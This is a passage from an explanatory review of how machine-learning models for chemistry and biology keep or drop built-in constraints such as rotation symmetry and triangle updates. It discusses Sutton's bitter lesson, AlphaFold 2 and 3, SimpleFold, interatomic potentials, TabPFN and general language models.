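| Elhag and colleagues | The order of atoms is irrelevant; coordinates are measured from the molecule's centre; forces come from an energy |
| Kreiman and colleagues | The order of atoms is irrelevant during fine-tuning |

In the rigid-body study, forcing objects to stay rigid improved accuracy substantially, so Brehmer and colleagues gave both transformers this constraint.

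Kreiman and colleagues tested whether their model could learn that the order of atoms is irrelevant. They gave it information about the order, and after training, shuffling the atoms changed its predicted energies by less than 5 meV on average, which was under 5% of its error. Because this symmetry is easy to build in, they still do not recommend leaving it out.

Success with rotations may not carry over to other symmetries. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that the recent scientific models without built-in equivariance are mostly transformers, and that their tasks involve only a few symmetries, including some that transformers learn efficiently. Augmentation also has to cover the whole symmetry, because nothing in a plain network's architecture extends it to orientations missing from the training data. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot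 generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), augmentation over all orientations closed the gap in accuracy but never made the symmetry exact.

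## What systems in use have kept and dropped

When the developers of a successful system drop a constraint, they usually also change the data, the computing power and the training method. Working systems can therefore show that a task is possible without a constraint, but not how much the constraint helped. Measuring that takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Working systems do show which constraints developers keep when they are free to choose.

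### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument from this record is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton observes that most researchers work as if the available computing power were constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Search and learning can use this extra power, while human knowledge often complicates a method in ways that prevent it from doing so. Sutton says that building in such knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds progress back.

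| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding, used to reduce the need for search | Search, with positions evaluated by a network that learned from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
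| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Convolutional networks |

The winning systems still had some knowledge built in. A Go program that learns by playing itself needs the exact rules of Go. Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, but convolution, his example of success in vision, builds in a symmetry.

In chess and Go, a faster computer also produces more data, because the program can play more games against itself and the rules determine who won each one. But a faster computer cannot measure the solubility of a new compound. Some methods in quantum chemistry, like Go programs, can train without outside data. Mroz and colleagues describe networks that represent a molecule's wavefunction, the quantum-mechanical description of its electrons. The energy computed from an approximate wavefunction cannot be lower than the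 true minimum, apart from sampling error, so any change that lowers it is an improvement. Mroz and colleagues compare this training to self-play. So far these methods work for molecules with fewer than 100 electrons.

### From hand-made features to transformers

Computer vision is the closest example to chemistry because its researchers removed built-in knowledge in stages. Early systems used features such as SIFT, which describes a small region of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. SIFT's designers chose what to measure and made the result insensitive to changes in size and rotation. According to the *Spiers Memorial Lecture*, the deep learning revolution began with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics processors that classified images much more accurately than models with hand-designed features.

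A convolutional network learns its own features, but its design limits which features it can learn. If a layer that turns a 100 × 100 pixel image into another grid of the same size had a separate weight for every pair of input pixel and output, it would have 100 million weights. A convolution that applies one 3 × 3 pattern detector everywhere has nine. This reduction relies on the assumptions that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image.

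The Vision Transformer of 2020 removed most of the first assumption. It cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. According to lydianottingham's newsletter post *the bitter lesson six years on*, the model took the lead once its developers trained it on more than 300 million images. With less data it can fall behind, as it did on the two smaller image collections that Goldblum and colleagues tested.

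Even the vision transformer has some knowledge of images built in. Pixels in the same patch enter the network together, so the design still makes some use of which pixels are close to each other, and the network processes every patch with the same weights. Designers also choose which altered copies of the images to train on.

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In CASP14, a blind test in 2020, its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) attributes this accuracy to an architecture and training procedure based on evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints.

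The evolutionary knowledge comes from *alignments*, which line up the sequences of related proteins. If two positions tend to mutate together, the residues there are probably in contact. The network keeps a table with an entry for each pair of residues and refines it with *triangle updates*, which use the entries for A–C and B–C to revise the entry for A–B. The triangle inequality motivates these updates. If A is 5 Å from C and C is 6 Å from B, then A and B can be at most 11 Å apart. The updates are a soft bias because they make consistent distances easier to learn but do not enforce them. The part of the network that places the residues in space imposes rotation symmetry as a hard constraint.

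AlphaFold 2 also left out a constraint that is certainly true, that neighbouring residues in a protein are bonded together. The network moves each residue as a free-floating piece and often breaks the chain. Jumper and colleagues explain that this lets it refine all parts of the structure at once, without solving the difficult problem of keeping every loop closed. A penalty late in training encourages correct bonds, and a conventional force field enforces them after prediction. This step removes impossible geometry but does not improve the accuracy scores.

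The physicist Cranmer suggested in a September 2025 essay that constrained models perform worse because they are hard to train, not because of the restriction itself. AlphaFold 2's broken chains fit that explanation, as do the experiments in which temporarily relaxing a symmetry improved training.

AlphaFold 3 dropped much more. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. Backbone pieces and side-chain angles suit amino acids but are awkward for molecules in general. They had also found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly.

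They replaced that module with a *diffusion model*. In training, it receives atomic coordinates with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from noise and removes the noise step by step. The model has no built-in rotation symmetry, so it trains on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure.

| Knowledge | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
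| Alignments of related sequences | Used throughout the 48 main blocks | Used in four simpler blocks |
| Table of residue pairs with triangle updates | Kept through 48 blocks | Kept through 48 blocks, now also covering other molecules |
| Rotation symmetry | Built into the structure module | Learned from rotated copies |
| Local geometry | Rigid backbone pieces and side-chain angles | Reference structures supplied as input |
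| Rules against impossible structures | Training penalties and a final force-field step | Penalties when ranking finished predictions |
| Predictions by earlier models in the training data | Yes, from an earlier round of its own training | Yes, from AlphaFold 2 and a related model |

The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* says that AlphaFold 3's new structure module dropped almost everything people had believed made AlphaFold 2 successful, while the changes to the rest of the network were moderate. People who cite AlphaFold 3 as proof that domain knowledge is unnecessary usually mention only the structure module.

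AlphaFold 3 predicted protein structures and protein–protein contacts more accurately than its predecessor, and it beat specialised tools in all but one of the categories tested. This shows that a model can reach the highest accuracy on this task without built-in rotation symmetry. It doesn't show that removing the symmetry helped, because so much else changed at once.

On a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of the new design's predictions had the wrong *chirality*, meaning that part of a molecule came out as its mirror image. The inputs included reference structures with the right chirality, and the ranking penalised such errors, but they still occurred. The missing rotation symmetry probably did not cause them, because no rotation turns a left hand into a right hand, so a rotation-equivariant model could make the same mistake.

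Diffusion also caused the model to wrongly predict compact structure in regions of a protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by training the model partly on the older model's predictions, which show such regions as long loose loops. They thus used data to supply what the new architecture had lost.

### Protein models in 2025 and 2026

SimpleFold, from Apple, goes furthest in removing protein-specific design. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, use standard transformer blocks with no alignments, no table of residue pairs and no triangle updates, and train on randomly rotated structures. These are average TM-scores, which measure the similarity between predicted and true shapes and equal 1 for a perfect match:

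| Model | Alignments | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold and SimpleFold both replace alignments with the output of a language model trained on protein sequences. SimpleFold does slightly worse than ESMFold on one benchmark and slightly better on the other, so a plain transformer can do about as well without triangle updates. Both do much worse than AlphaFold 2 on the harder proteins. This suggests that the evolutionary information in alignments is harder to replace than the geometric design, although the models also differ in their training data and methods.

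SimpleFold's training data contain much of the knowledge that its architecture lacks. About 160,000 of its roughly 9 million training structures come from experiments. The rest, more than 98%, are predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, both of which use triangle updates. SimpleFold also receives the typical 3D shape of each amino acid, computed using chemical rules. Its success shows that a general architecture can learn from the predictions of specialised models, but it doesn't show that the architecture could have learned the same from the experimental structures alone.

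Most leading models have kept the specialised design. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) calls AlphaFold 3's main block the de facto standard for this task and proposes a simpler version that keeps one of the two kinds of triangle update. In *Triangles Are All You Need* (2026), Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues list Boltz-2, RosettaFold-3 and Protenix-v2 among the models that use both kinds. Some newer models have also widened the table of pairs, from 128 numbers per pair in AlphaFold 3 to 256 in Protenix-v2.

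Developers keep these updates despite their heavy computation, which grows with the cube of a protein's length, so a protein twice as long takes eight times as much. Moradzadeh and colleagues designed a cheaper operation, TriHyena, and tested it in a controlled experiment. They trained three versions of RosettaFold-3 for a shorter time than the original. The versions had the same overall design and differed only in how they updated the table. The scores measure how well distances between nearby atoms match experiment, with 1 as a perfect match:

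| Version | Single proteins | Protein–protein contacts | Protein–drug contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard triangle updates | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
| One kind replaced by TriHyena | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Both kinds replaced | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

When TriHyena revises the entry for A–B, it reads the entries that link A to other residues but not those that link B to them, which are the third side of the triangle. Replacing one of the two kinds of standard update with TriHyena made no measurable difference. Replacing both hardly affected predictions for single proteins but made predictions of contacts between molecules clearly worse. The missing third side may be the reason, but Moradzadeh and colleagues mention two other possible reasons: the models were trained on shorter pieces than they were tested on, and TriHyena depends on the arbitrary order in which molecules are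 listed.

Built-in rotation symmetry has also returned in some systems. *Pearl* (2025), a model of how drugs bind to proteins, uses a rotation-equivariant diffusion module, and its developers report that it outperforms all earlier models. They also trained it on large amounts of synthetic data and gave it known structures as templates, so the symmetry may explain only part of the improvement.

### Interatomic potentials in use

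Widely used interatomic potentials also differ on rotation symmetry. UMA, which Meta released in 2025, builds it in and derives forces from an energy. Its training set of about half a billion structures is among the largest in the field, so a shortage of data does not explain why its developers kept the symmetry. Orb-v3, which Orbital Materials released the same year, leaves rotation symmetry to be learned from data. It comes in a version that derives forces from an energy and a faster version that predicts them directly. UMA and Orb-v3 both ignore the order in which atoms are listed and use only the atoms' relative positions. The NequIP and PET models of 2026 also differ on whether they build in rotation symmetry, and they have similar accuracy.

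Developers add some domain knowledge outside the network. The equivariant potential MACE-MP-0 was trained on 150,000 inorganic crystals and, after fine-tuning on a few examples, can simulate systems as different as small proteins. The *Spiers Memorial Lecture* notes that the model's developers still added a standard formula for dispersion, a weak long-range attraction between atoms, because the model did not handle long-range interactions well enough on its own.

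### TabPFN and synthetic training data

A designer can also give a general architecture a bias by generating the data it learns from. TabPFN, a transformer for tables first described in 2022 by a group in Freiburg, learns from millions of artificial tables. A program makes each table by drawing a random set of causes and effects and generating rows from it. The transformer receives some rows with their labels and learns to predict the labels of the rest. A chemist can then give it a real table containing both labelled and new compounds, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

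The oatmeal example shows how the generator determines the bias. Suppose every artificial table has eight bowls, and the generator makes each possible number of tasty bowls equally likely. After seeing six bowls that are not tasty, a well-trained network will predict with probability 7/8 that the next one is not tasty either. If the generator chose every label by coin toss, the same network could learn only to predict 1/2, as the no-free-lunch theorems require.

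TabPFN's generator favours simple causal relationships and contains no chemistry. The version published in 2025 works best on tables of up to 10,000 rows, where its developers found it more accurate than boosted decision trees, the usual choice for small tables. This is good evidence that a general bias can work with little data. But a chemist still has to choose the table's columns, and if these are descriptors, they give the model chemical knowledge.

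### General-purpose language models

Language models learn from text instead of artificial tables. As described at the start, models such as GPT-6 Astra beat specialised chemistry models where data were scarce, and there is a similar example in biology. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* (Ashyrmamatov, Gwak and colleagues, 2026) describes GenePT, which represents genes using a general language model's encoding of text about them. GenePT reportedly outperformed some models trained on biological measurements, including Geneformer, which learned from the activity of genes in single cells. The text contains what biologists have found out about each gene, so GenePT also benefits from domain knowledge.

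General models have the advantage of training on much more text. Alampara and colleagues report that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 200 times as many as the largest open collection of chemistry text, which has about 75 billion. The datasets in that collection range from 5.8 billion tokens to just 1,935, for one on materials for storing hydrogen. The smallest could not train a specialised network alone, but a general model can combine it with what it has learned from other data.

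Writing chemistry as text adds its own bias. Alampara and colleagues note that models can generalise differently when the same data are worded differently. Text is also an awkward format for 3D structure. The *Spiers Memorial Lecture* reported in 2024 that language models could write out crystal structures atom by atom about as well as more specialised methods, but failed to capture the geometry behind some material properties.

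### How chemists see the balance

The *Spiers Memorial Lecture* accepts Sutton's warning but does not conclude that chemists should stop building their knowledge into their systems. Text and images are abundant, but each chemical data point requires an experiment or a high-quality simulation. In 2024 the lecture still considered expert systems with written reaction rules the most effective way to plan a synthesis, perhaps because reaction data are hard to collect.

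Machine learning for quantum chemistry is a harder case to interpret. Mroz and colleagues call quantum mechanics a strong inductive bias that should help models extrapolate to larger systems. They are surprised that these methods have brought only marginal gains and that most researchers still use simple formulas from 30 or 40 years ago. They suggest that this may be an instance of the bitter lesson, in which simpler methods with more data and computing power eventually win. The quantum chemistry methods also require extra expertise and involve approximations whose errors are hard to control, which could also explain the slow progress.

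The lecture also suggests that specialised methods can help in developing general ones. Better hand-designed algorithms make simulations faster and predictions more accurate, and their output can be used to train models with fewer built-in assumptions. SimpleFold's developers, for example, trained it on millions of structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold.
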